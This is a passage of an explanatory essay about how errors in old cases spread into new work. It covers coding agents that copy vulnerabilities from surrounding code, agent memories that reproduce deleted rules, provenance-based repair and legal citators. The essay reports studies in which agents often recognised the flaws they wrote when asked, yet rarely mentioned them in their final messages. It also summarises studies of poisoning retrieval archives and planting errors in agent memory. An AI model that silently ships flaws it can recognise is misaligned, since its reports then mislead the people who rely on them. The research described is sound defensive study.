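| No archive | None | Measures the model's own habits |
| Unrelated archive | Old code for other kinds of task | Shows the effect of simply having more text to read |
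| Shared archive | The same relevant solutions for every team | Shows whether a common archive makes teams' code more alike |
| Separate archives | Different relevant solutions for each team | Shows whether different precedents keep teams' code varied |

The researchers would measure similarity within each team's code and between teams, using one measure of wording and one of method, and compare equal numbers of functions each time. They would repeat every task several times because a model's answers vary by chance. They would also test whether the programs work. In half the tasks, the request would specify the library and the method, so the researchers would know which choices they had left open and could test Burtch's explanation directly. A second round with human programmers would be necessary because people reject and rewrite some of what a model gives them.

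The researchers could also put a harmless marker in the archive. If all its programs used the random seed 1729 instead of the usual 42, they could trace what the model had copied by counting how often 1729 appeared in new code. Planting a small security flaw instead would show whether errors spread in the same way.

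## How flaws in existing code reappear in new code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks in two versions of the same project. In one version, the existing code contained vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an outsider could use to read private data or crash the program. In the other, the same code had the proper safeguards.

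The comparison is like giving two groups of architects the same brief for a café terrace, along with an old plan that has a safe ramp in one group's copy and a ramp that is too steep in the other's. If the second group drew steep ramps more often, the old plan would be the likely reason. Each agent also ran the same model in both versions, so its training could not explain a difference.

### Web services and C projects

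In the first setting, agents wrote a web backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server and handles the data. The 96 tasks covered 24 services, such as an auction tracker, each in four programming frameworks. The project could hold up to five finished services next to the empty folder for the new one, which did not need them. The team prepared these neighbours with and without safeguards against seven classes of weakness, such as poorly protected passwords and missing permission checks. A third condition had no neighbours. Every neighbour passed all tests of its ordinary functions, so an agent that only ran it would have seen nothing wrong.

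The second setting used five open-source projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. Programs in these languages can easily read or write outside their allotted memory. Sun and colleagues took vulnerabilities of this kind that the projects had since fixed, removed the code around each one, and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description that did not mention the danger. Similar code existed elsewhere in each project, and the team edited it by hand to include or omit the matching safeguard, which gave 20 pairs of tasks.

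An edit to the surrounding code might have changed whether the program was safe, regardless of what the agent wrote. To rule this out, the team put the original flawed code and its official repair into both versions of each project. The flawed code crashed in both, and the repaired code worked in both.

The main measure was

secure pass rate = (attempts that work and show no tested vulnerability) / (all attempts)

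A backend had to pass every functional test and every security test. In C and C++, the project only had to build and then survive an input known to trigger the old flaw. A program could therefore pass with a flaw that nobody had tested for.

### Results by agent

The backend tests covered three agents: GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. All three did worse when the neighbouring code was insecure than when there was none, and better when it was secure.

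| Agent | Insecure neighbours compared with none (points) | Secure neighbours compared with none (points) | Gap between secure and insecure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

These differences are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. In the C and C++ tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate was 91.0% when the surrounding code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. The paper reports this as a 49.0% drop, but relative to the 91.0% rate, the drop is 54%.

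Each agent made 288 attempts per condition in the backend tests, so chance could shift its score by three or four points. The drop for any single agent is therefore weak evidence, but the effect is more believable because all three agents' scores moved in the same direction. The effect also grew with the number of neighbours, at least when the agents were told to follow the existing style. Five secure neighbours helped more than one, and five insecure neighbours did more harm than one.

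The C and C++ results are much clearer. These tests added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three agents, and each of the five made 100 attempts per condition. The gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code averaged 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, and the other four averaged about 32 points, with none below 25.

The 3.4 figure compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code, while the 35.4 figure compares insecure code with secure code. On the second comparison, the backend gap is 7.8 points, still less than a quarter of the gap in C and C++. Sun and colleagues think this is because the C and C++ tasks forced agents to rely on existing code. An agent can write a new web service without opening the neighbouring folder, but it has to read the surrounding code to fill in a missing part of a C function.

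The selection of tasks probably matters too. From 1,507 recorded vulnerabilities, the team kept the 804 whose repair changed a single function, and then the 253 with similar code elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. Every task therefore came with existing code to imitate, and one missing safeguard could decide the result. A backend can fail for many reasons unrelated to the code around it, so that code has less influence on the result. The 35.4 points were measured in projects that contained a close match, and the effect on everyday programming tasks is presumably smaller.

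The gap also reflects both the harm done by bad examples and the help given by good ones. In the backend tests, good examples accounted for slightly more than half of it. The gap for C and C++ cannot be divided this way, because the agents could not have done those tasks without the surrounding project.

### A missing length check

One task came from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that gives a new file on the card its address. The function takes the address of the parent folder and adds a two-byte number for the file. If another file already has that number, it tries the next one.

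The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each address. Suppose there is room for 16 bytes and the parent's address already fills 15. The two new bytes then run one byte past the end and overwrite whatever is there. A bounds check prevents this by comparing the length of the address with the available space before writing anything, and stopping with an error if the address won't fit.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project for functions with similar names and found one that does the same job for MyEID, another type of card. In the secure version of the project, the MyEID function had a bounds check. The agent wrote that it would copy the block word for word, and the copied code included the check. The finished program handled the test input safely.

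In the insecure version, the MyEID function lacked the check. The agent remarked that the function contained "the same path-allocation pattern" and copied that pattern too. This time the program crashed on the test input. After the edit, the agent had checked the formatting of its change and looked for a way to compile the file, but neither step could have revealed the missing check.

In terms of case-based reasoning, the agent retrieved a similar case, reused it and made only a weak attempt to revise it. The missing check, a latent flaw in the old function, became an inherited error in the new one.

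### Flaws that did not fit the task

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a flawed project makes an agent careless in general. They gave agents neighbours whose weaknesses could not occur in the new service. For example, an agent writing a service without passwords might see neighbours that protect passwords badly. Even when agents were told to follow the existing style, the security of the new code changed little, and in no consistent direction.

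In a further test, the neighbours had only one class of weakness at a time. The new code then usually had more flaws of that class and about as many of the others. The largest increases were for poorly protected credentials and two other classes. The agent therefore probably copies the way the neighbours do a particular job, rather than inferring from their flaws that security is unimportant in the project.

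People may respond to existing flaws more broadly than agents do. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) asked 29 developers to extend small programs, half of which the researchers had deliberately filled with poor shortcuts. Developers who worked on the poor programs were more likely to rewrite functions they could have reused, choose uninformative names and introduce other faults. The researchers suggest that developers may take visible neglect as a sign that neglect is acceptable, though unconscious imitation or low morale could also explain the result. The study did not cover security, and its shortcuts were probably easier to notice than a missing bounds check, so the contrast with agents is only suggestive.

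If agents copy specific patterns, a flawed case does the most damage when it closely matches the new task. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, with older models, the share of generated code that was vulnerable rose from 28% with the least similar retrieved examples to 53% with the most similar, partly because the most similar examples were also more often vulnerable themselves.

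### Spotting the flaw afterwards

An inability to recognize these flaws does not explain why the agents copied them. The team asked three agents whether each flawed program they had written in the insecure C and C++ projects contained any bugs, and why they had written it that way. The team asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that neither answer could influence the other. An answer about bugs counted only if it named the specific flaw, and an explanation only if it said that the agent had followed other code with a similar flaw.

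| Answer | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw when asked about bugs | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| Said it had followed similarly flawed code | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

The two averages add up to about 146%, so on average the agent must have given both answers for at least 46% of the flawed programs. Yet agents rarely mentioned the problem unless asked. In their final messages, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw for 11.8% of its flawed programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

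The recognition rate may overstate how well the agents recognize flaws. Asking an agent about bugs encourages it to report some, and the team did not ask about the secure programs, so the results don't show how often an agent would have reported the same flaw in code that did not have it. The agents' explanations are also weak evidence by themselves, since an agent may give a plausible reason that had no influence on what it wrote. But the experiment shows, independently of those explanations, that the surrounding code changed the outcome, and in the OpenSC example the agent named the code it was using as a model before it made the edit.

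An agent can recognize a flaw and still write it because writing and reviewing direct its attention to different things. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) distinguishes between a model that cannot write a safeguard and one that does not infer that the task requires it. Most of these failures look like the second kind, because the task description did not mention the safeguard and the old code suggested that the job could be done without it. Kolodner's host similarly skipped questions when she reused an old menu. Asking the agent to look for bugs prompts it to reconsider whether the safeguard is needed.

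A missing check may even look deliberate. A function can safely omit a length check if another part of the program has already done it, so a programmer who sees several similar functions without one may assume that the length is checked elsewhere. Sun and colleagues made sure that each project contained enough information to work out that the safeguard was necessary, but finding it takes more reading than copying a function does.

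In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models and coding agents and found that a good understanding of secure-coding principles strongly predicted secure code. However, some models recognized the relevant principle and still failed to apply it.

Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* summarizes a 2026 study in which AI agents rebuilt 200 features where people had once found and fixed a vulnerability. In the failures that the study analysed, agents named the right defence in their plans and then wrote code without it. Checkmarx, which sells security software, commissioned the study. The benchmark used features where the flawed approach is the natural one, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

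Without extra steps, agents in that study produced features that both worked and were secure in 24–36% of tasks. Planning for threats before writing the code raised this to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, at about two and a half times the cost of writing the code alone. Sun and colleagues also recommend a review after the code is finished, though they did not test whether agents would repair the flaws they found. If an agent wrote 50 flawed functions and a review caught 70% of them, 15 would remain even if every flaw caught was repaired.

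### House style and warnings

Someone who gives an agent a task in an established project may reasonably ask it to follow the house style. In the experiment, this instruction made the agents more sensitive to existing code, whether good or bad. Insecure surrounding code lowered GLM 5.3's score by 4.5 points without the instruction and by 9.0 points with it. In C and C++, all five agents wrote less secure code in insecure projects with the instruction than without it.

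| Instruction added to the C and C++ tasks | Gap between secure and insecure projects, from the least to the most affected agent (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 |

The last row combines two separate instructions. One told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the backend tests, this returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it had reached without neighbours. It helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. But all three agents gained less from secure neighbours with this warning than with the house-style instruction. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general, without making them better at telling good code from bad. Collins described the same trade-off in people who saw a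 computer's predictions.

The other instruction, a single sentence, asked for good security practice without mentioning existing code. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate in C and C++ from 91% to 100% in secure projects and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. The agent still failed in about a third of its attempts in insecure projects.

AI coding assistants may repeat flaws in existing code even when told to ignore that code. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor on files containing defective code that a programmer had disabled but not deleted. The disabled code led the assistants to write more defects, and telling them to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. They also completed flawed patterns that were only partly present, so they were not just copying word for word. The designers who had to avoid straws faced a similar difficulty, though nothing suggests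 that the cause is the same in software as in human memory.

Repairing existing code is more reliable than warning an agent about its flaws, because the repair removes the bad example the agent could follow. Sun and colleagues recommend making repairs before giving the agent new work. But a team can repair only the flaws it has found, so warnings are most necessary for the ones it has missed.

### When past code makes new code safer

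Copying existing code also spreads safeguards. Secure neighbouring code improved the security of GPT-5.6 Sol's work more than insecure neighbouring code reduced it, even though the model was not instructed to look at either. The benefit nearly disappeared when the prompt asked for good security practice, which suggests that the secure examples mostly prompted agents to add safeguards they could already write.

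Past failures can also help a system write secure code. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of real vulnerabilities, built for the paper. Each case contains the cause of the flaw, the flawed code, the general method of repair and the repaired code. Before writing code, the system predicts which weaknesses the request might lead to and searches the archive for cases about them. On one test, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 64.68% to 77.45%.

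When the team replaced this method with an ordinary similarity search, the share was 73.40%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. Gadey and colleagues explain that the rest was lost because code that does a similar job may have quite different weaknesses, while the most useful warning may come from code that does something else. The same problem arose in Kolodner's example of the battles.

Like the insecure projects, this archive contains flawed code, but each flaw comes with a label and a repair. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the label itself contributes. The results still fit Kolodner's argument that an archive should keep its failures and mark them as such.

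### A snippet from 2010

Programmers were copying flawed code long before AI agents did it for them. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced one example through about fifteen years. It is a few lines of JavaScript for a simple file server, a program that sends visitors files from a public folder. The code did not check that the requested file was in that folder, so it could also send private files from elsewhere on the machine. Programmers call this a path traversal flaw.

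The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010, on a GitHub service for sharing snippets. A commenter warned about the flaw in 2012. When another raised the same concern in 2014, a third developer tested the code and declared it safe. In 2018 someone repeated the warning, and someone else insisted that the code was fine. By then the pattern had reached community-written documentation for Mozilla developers, where it remained until 2022. It had also appeared in several programming courses and in answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, including on a page with more than 758,000 views.

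The developers who tested the code had good reason to trust it, because browsers and other common tools tidy up a web address before sending it, which hides the flaw. The developers did carry out the revise step, but with a test that the code was almost certain to pass.

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the pattern, examined 40,546 projects and confirmed the flaw in 1,756 of them by running the code. The true number is probably higher, since many programs would not run automatically. Some of these projects may not descend from the 2010 snippet, because programmers could write such simple code independently. But the number of newly affected projects grew until 2017, soon after the pattern reached popular sites.

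The researchers then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a file server of this kind. Of the 80 programs, 76 had the flaw. After a follow-up request to make the code secure, 42 still had it. When the first request asked for secure code, 56 of 80 programs had the flaw. These are old models, including GPT-3.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The chatbots had no project to search, so the flaw reached their code by a different route from the one Sun and colleagues studied. The models may have learned it from public code during training, or they may have arrived at it independently. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) provides some evidence that models copy bugs they have learned. Seven older models completed code in places where programmers had previously made mistakes, and 44.44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. Some short bugs would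 match by chance, but probably not this many.

Repairs spread much more slowly than the flaw had. Akhoundali and colleagues gave 464 projects full details and a proposed fix, and 63 repaired the code. Some maintainers replied that they used the code only for testing, two mistook the report for spam, and other projects no longer had maintainers. Correcting the original snippet would not repair these copies or remove the pattern from a trained model. An agent working in an unrepaired project can still find the old file server and copy it into new code.

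## How errors persist when new results are stored as cases

The coding agents copied flaws from old code in a single step. In practice, the new code usually joins the project, where a later agent can copy it. The same can happen in any archive that stores work based on its earlier cases. Suppose an architect copies the café plan with the ramp that is too steep, and the council approves and files the copy. The next architect's search may return both plans, and each will make the other's ramp look acceptable.

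Storing results does little harm if someone tests them first, which is why the revise step comes before the retain step in case-based reasoning. In *Case Provenance*, Leake and Whitehead (2007) argued that researchers had taken this testing for granted. They used the term "fallacy of feedback" for the common assumption in early work that a system would soon receive feedback on whether each solution had worked, so every stored case could be treated as correct.

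Feedback is often late or missing. In one reported case, a help desk heard back from fewer than 8% of its users on average. A manufacturer may learn of a fault months or years after a product goes on sale, and has to design new products in the meantime. Some decisions prevent feedback altogether. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Feedback can also be incomplete. The recipe program CHEF once repaired a dish by cooking two ingredients separately because they interfered with each other. If it later replaces both with ingredients that cook well together, it will still cook the new ones separately. The dish turns out well, so nobody complains, and every recipe derived from it may repeat the unnecessary step.

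### Three loan applications

Leake and Whitehead illustrate the problem using a program that decides on loans by copying the decision in the most similar stored case. Everyone asks for $20,000, so similarity depends only on income. The archive starts with two applicants, one who earned $40,000 and was refused and one who earned $125,000 and was approved. Three more people then apply, with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and the program stores each decision as a new case.

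Suppose they apply in that order. The first applicant's income is $20,000 away from the refused case and $65,000 away from the granted one, so the program refuses. The applicant with $80,000 is $20,000 away from this new refusal, so the program refuses again. The applicant with $100,000 is $20,000 away from the latest refusal and $25,000 away from the granted loan, so the program refuses that application too.

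If they apply in reverse order, the program first grants the loan to the applicant with $100,000, whose nearest case is the old approval. It then grants the loan to the applicant with $80,000, who is $20,000 away from the new approval and $40,000 away from the old refusal. The last applicant, with $60,000, is $20,000 away from both a refusal and an approval.

| Income | Judged by the two original cases alone | Lowest income applies first | Highest income applies first |
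|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | Refused | Refused | Tie |
| $80,000 | Refused | Refused | Granted |
| $100,000 | Granted | Refused | Granted |

When the lowest income comes first, the cutoff for approval moves from $82,500 to $112,500, although the bank has learned nothing new about who repays. The archive then contains four refusals and one approval. Three of the refusals were copies of the first and add no evidence to it, but a loan officer might take all four as strong support for refusing someone who earns $105,000. She would find no obvious mistake, because the program followed its rule correctly each time.

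The example is extreme because the archive starts with only two cases and the program consults only one. A bank that knows the outcomes of thousands of old loans would have a checked case close to most applicants. The danger is greater for unusual applications, where checked cases are rare and an officer probably most needs a precedent.

### Errors that grow with each generation

Leake and Whitehead then ran experiments with two public data sets, one on house prices around Boston and one on the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The archive started with 100 correct cases. To value a house, the program found the most similar one and adjusted its price for the difference in size. It stored the estimate as a new case and removed a random case to keep the archive at 100.

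An estimate based on a correct case is one generation away from the truth, an estimate based on that estimate is two generations away, and so on. When the program solved 1,000 problems without any corrections, the archive's average error grew with the average number of generations. Errors build up faster when they all go in the same direction. If every adjustment makes a price 3% too high, the tenth house in a chain is about 34% too expensive, because 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, they partly cancel, and the typical error after ten steps is about 3% × √10, or 9.5%.

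The researchers proposed storing each case's provenance, the record of which earlier cases it was derived from, so that someone who corrects a case can also find and repair the cases that depend on it. They tested this by simulating an expert who corrected one randomly chosen case after each of 200 new problems. With the best ways of passing corrections on to related cases, the error was 12% to 17% lower than when only the chosen case changed. Correcting all similar cases, whether or not they were related, worked about as well as correcting direct descendants on the abalone data but less well on the housing data.

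Provenance was even more useful for deciding what to check. When the expert corrected the case with the longest chain of adaptations behind it, the error was 75% lower for abalone and 82% lower for houses than when she corrected a random case. These gains probably depend on frequent corrections. If the expert again corrected one case per problem, she could fix almost every new estimate before the program derived another from it. A help desk that hears from fewer than 8% of its users could not correct cases that often. Leake and Whitehead note that both methods help less when a system adapts cases accurately, because each adaptation then adds little error.

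A correct case can also be a bad precedent. In another of their examples, a family pays too much for a house because it is near their babysitter. The recorded price is accurate, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong, but estimates based on it tend to be too high. With provenance, someone could see that most of these estimates were too high and add a warning to the case.

### Agents that follow their own records

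Many language-model agents now store records of their work and look them up for later tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about patients' records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent looked up the most similar past tasks and used their stored solutions as examples. The team started each agent with a small archive and compared four rules for adding to it.

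| What the agent added to its archive | Success with patient records | Success with driving | Success with network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule stands in for a careful human check. In the driving task, a path passed if it was close enough to the correct one. Storing every run made two of the three agents clearly worse than storing nothing, while storing only the runs that passed made all three better.

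The team also found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's solution resembled the stored solution. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a second, more convincing test, the driving agent looked up the same past tasks as before, but the team replaced its stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so the errors in its archive had been affecting its driving. When the agent stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, it fell further behind a version with error-free examples as it worked through the tasks. When it stored only checked runs, it started behind that version but had overtaken it after about 2,000 tasks. An archive of an agent's own work can therefore improve over time if the checks are good enough.

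Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. A current model would make fewer errors on the same tasks and so store fewer. But a better model may follow stored examples more closely, so its success rate without an archive does not show how much a bad archive would harm its performance.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents store general rules that they infer from past runs, either alongside the runs or instead of them. Suppose the council's agent wrongly concludes from one refusal that cafés may never have awnings, and stores this as a rule. It therefore refuses the next three cafés with awnings and files the decisions. An official then notices the rule and deletes it. When the agent next reviews its records for lessons, it finds four refusals and no approvals, and writes the same rule again.

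Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). Deleting a rule does not change the records of what the agent did while following it, or remove other rules the agent has already inferred from those records. The error won't necessarily return, because the agent may never look up those records again, or may read them more carefully next time.

The researchers tested four kinds of memory. In the first, the agent stored full records of its runs; in the second, only the rules it inferred; and in the third, both. In the fourth, which the researchers proposed and called Anti-Persistence, the agent stored only the records, inferred rules for the current task when this seemed useful, and discarded the rules afterwards. Three open models did household tasks described in text, online shopping and school science experiments. Each had ten rounds of 50 practice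 tasks, and the table gives its success rate on new tasks at the end.

| Model and task | Records | Rules | Both | Records and temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
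| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

On average, agents did worse when they stored rules, but there were exceptions. In household tasks, Llama and Qwen did about as well with rules alone as with records alone. In shopping and science tasks, Gemma did better with both rules and records than with records alone. In science, storing both also beat temporary rules by 2.2 points, though this gap is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Reflexion, an older method that keeps the agent's written reflections on its attempts, reached 98.0% with Gemma on household tasks, slightly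 above the 97.3% for temporary rules.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also compared discarding the temporary rules with storing them for later tasks. Storing them lowered Llama's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen's only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Perhaps Qwen writes fewer bad rules or is less likely to follow them.

These results show that stored rules can be harmful, but not that bad rules lead to new ones. To look for this effect, the researchers flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if they were based on records of runs that had used a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

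The researchers present this only as an association. Rules for hard tasks would look harmful because the tasks are hard, and so would later rules inferred from the same kind of task. The researchers also do not report how many rules were in each group. A better experiment would give some agents a false rule, let them work with it, delete it, and count how often they wrote it again. Agents that had never had the rule would show how often it appears by chance.

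Giving up stored rules means losing the good ones too. In a small test with 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded in 23% without rules, 20% with wrong rules and 40% with correct ones. Compared with having no rules, that is about one fewer success with wrong rules and five more with correct ones. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports gains of up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks from storing lessons with the conditions under which they apply.

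### Checking before storing

Checking results before storing them is the most direct way to keep errors from being reused, but if the check is poor, it may be better to store nothing new. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, an agent working with patient records succeeded more than twice as often when a language model decided what to store as when everything was stored. In driving, letting the model decide also worked better than storing everything, but the agent would have done better still by storing nothing new.

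A rule can also pass a check and still make results worse. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 check new shopping rules before Qwen stored them, success with rules alone rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to their own system lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. They do not explain the drop, but permanent rules that are right for most tasks may have interfered with temporary ones written for the task at hand.

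A check before storage cannot detect a fault that appears only later, such as an awning collapsing in its third winter. A sound case can also become outdated after it is stored, for example when the law on ramps changes. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and can still appear highly relevant in a search. Storing only successes also discards the failures that Kolodner wanted to keep as warnings.

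### Deleting cases that lead to bad results

A system can judge cases by how later tasks turn out, instead of trying to predict which will be useful. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a stored run if tasks that used it as an example turned out badly on average. With patient records and the strict check, for instance, the system deleted a run that had served as an example at least five times if no more than 70% of the resulting answers were right. This rule could also remove accurate but misleading cases, like the babysitter's neighbour.

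| Who judged the results | Deletion | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the known answer | No | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Comparison with the known answer | Yes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model | No | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Yes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the judge was reliable. When a language model judged the results, deletion made two of the three agents worse, probably because it sometimes removed good examples. Deletion also kept the archive small, which is a traditional aim of such maintenance (Schack, 2023, *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*). When Xiong and colleagues also removed runs that the agent rarely looked up, the archive for patient records shrank from 1,012 runs to 248, and the agent still did better than with the full archive.

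But deleting a case does not delete what the system has derived from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a memory system that wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The system shows its language model old memories when writing new ones, so a detail can pass from one memory to the next. If a user deletes the original message, copies of its details remain in these memories.

Watching the agent's answers may not reveal the copies either. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports that errors planted in the memories of two small models faded from the models' ordinary answers sooner than from their memories. Specific questions could still bring the errors out. An official who deleted a faulty case and then saw a few good answers might wrongly conclude that the error was gone.

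### Tracing what came from a bad case

Provenance lets a system find such copies. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, built a modern version of the repair that Leake and Whitehead proposed. When someone deletes or corrects an item, their system follows the links to everything derived from it and withdraws those items. It then tries to rebuild them from sources that are still valid, and restores them only if they pass a set of tests.

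Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. The new system left none, but this follows from its design, since the team gave it a complete set of links and it withdraws everything they lead to. Depending on the test, it restored only 5% to 45% of the withdrawn items it classified as repairable, and some of those it did not restore may have been sound.

Missing links are a more serious problem. When the team removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. Suppose an item is connected to the faulty source only through a chain of 20 links, each with a 1% chance of being missing. The chance that all 20 are present is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the system would overlook the item about 18% of the time. With 5% of the links missing, it would overlook the item about 64% of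 the time, close to the 61.8% that the team measured. This calculation is a simplification, since the real connections need not form a single chain.

Many systems would have larger gaps. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems that condense old memories into summaries have often already destroyed the links needed for a repair. An architect who remembers a ramp from an earlier project and draws it again leaves no link to that project.

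Provenance can also help an agent before it acts. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a false rule that a household task is finished once an object is next to a lit lamp. The record of the run that produced the rule contradicts it, but an agent that sees only the rule cannot know this. The paper's system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to its original run and prompts the agent to check that run if the lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

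Agents scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. Of the tasks that the agent normally solved without memory, it failed 9.7% when it tried again without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with lessons and links. Even the lessons alone therefore prevented more of these failures than they caused.

Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks the agent had solved every time without memory. In 52% of them, the agent had followed something in its memory, but only 20% involved a false lesson. In the others, the agent applied a sound lesson where it did not belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one, so removing every false lesson would not have prevented those failures.

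This experiment could not reveal one limit of looking up the source, because all the stored runs came from an agent working without memory and no earlier rule had influenced them. If the council's agent looks up the cases behind its rule against awnings, it will find four real refusals, but three of them happened only because of the rule. To discount those three, it would need to know which rules it was following when it made each decision, as well as which decisions each rule came from.

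### Marking withdrawn cases

When a court overrules an old judgment, by contrast, the judgment stays in the archive, and lawyers rely on services called citators to warn them that it may no longer be good law. The best known in the United States are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. An archive of designs could likewise keep a withdrawn plan and mark it as withdrawn. The search would stop offering the plan as a model but could still show it, with the reason for its withdrawal, to anyone about to make the same mistake. An agent looking for lessons in its old records would also see that a later decision had rejected some of them.

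In law, such marks have proved hard to keep accurate. In *Is it a “Good” Case?* (LLRX, 2019), Niedringhaus reviews a study by Paul Hellyer of three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. It covered 357 instances in which at least one of them reported that a later case had treated an earlier one negatively, so it could not include any that all three had missed. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 instances, or 15%. Hellyer found that Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments and BCite more than two-thirds. Niedringhaus writes that such errors can also lead to further errors in how the citators treat other cases.

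Even an accurate mark needs interpretation. Vanderbilt Library warns in a research guide that a later court may have criticized a case on a different issue from the one a lawyer is using it for, so the lawyer has to read the later decision. If a search tool hid every marked case, users would lose the parts that are still sound, but a small warning might have little effect on a hurried officer.

Marking also requires someone to discover the fault and report it. A court that overrules a judgment publishes its reasons, but nobody may tell the council that an awning it approved has collapsed in another town. Marking the first steep ramp also doesn't automatically mark its copies. The same problem arises when a manufacturer recalls a medical device on which later devices were based. With provenance, the council could put a provisional mark on every plan derived from the first and remove it once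 someone had measured the ramp. If there were too many plans to check, it could start with those that had the most descendants. Leake and Whitehead suggested this approach but did not test it.

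## Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices

In the United States, the makers of most medical devices get permission to sell a new product by showing that it resembles an older one. The application names the older device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of recalls, so researchers can check whether devices based on faulty ones tend to fail too. Few other archives of precedents allow this. People chose the precedents in these records, so the recall figures reflect human and regulatory practice, not the effects of AI.

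### How the 510(k) route works

The route is named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Suppose a company has designed an infusion pump with a new kind of battery. The pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. The company first looks for a predicate, an older device legally on the market that can serve as the point of comparison.

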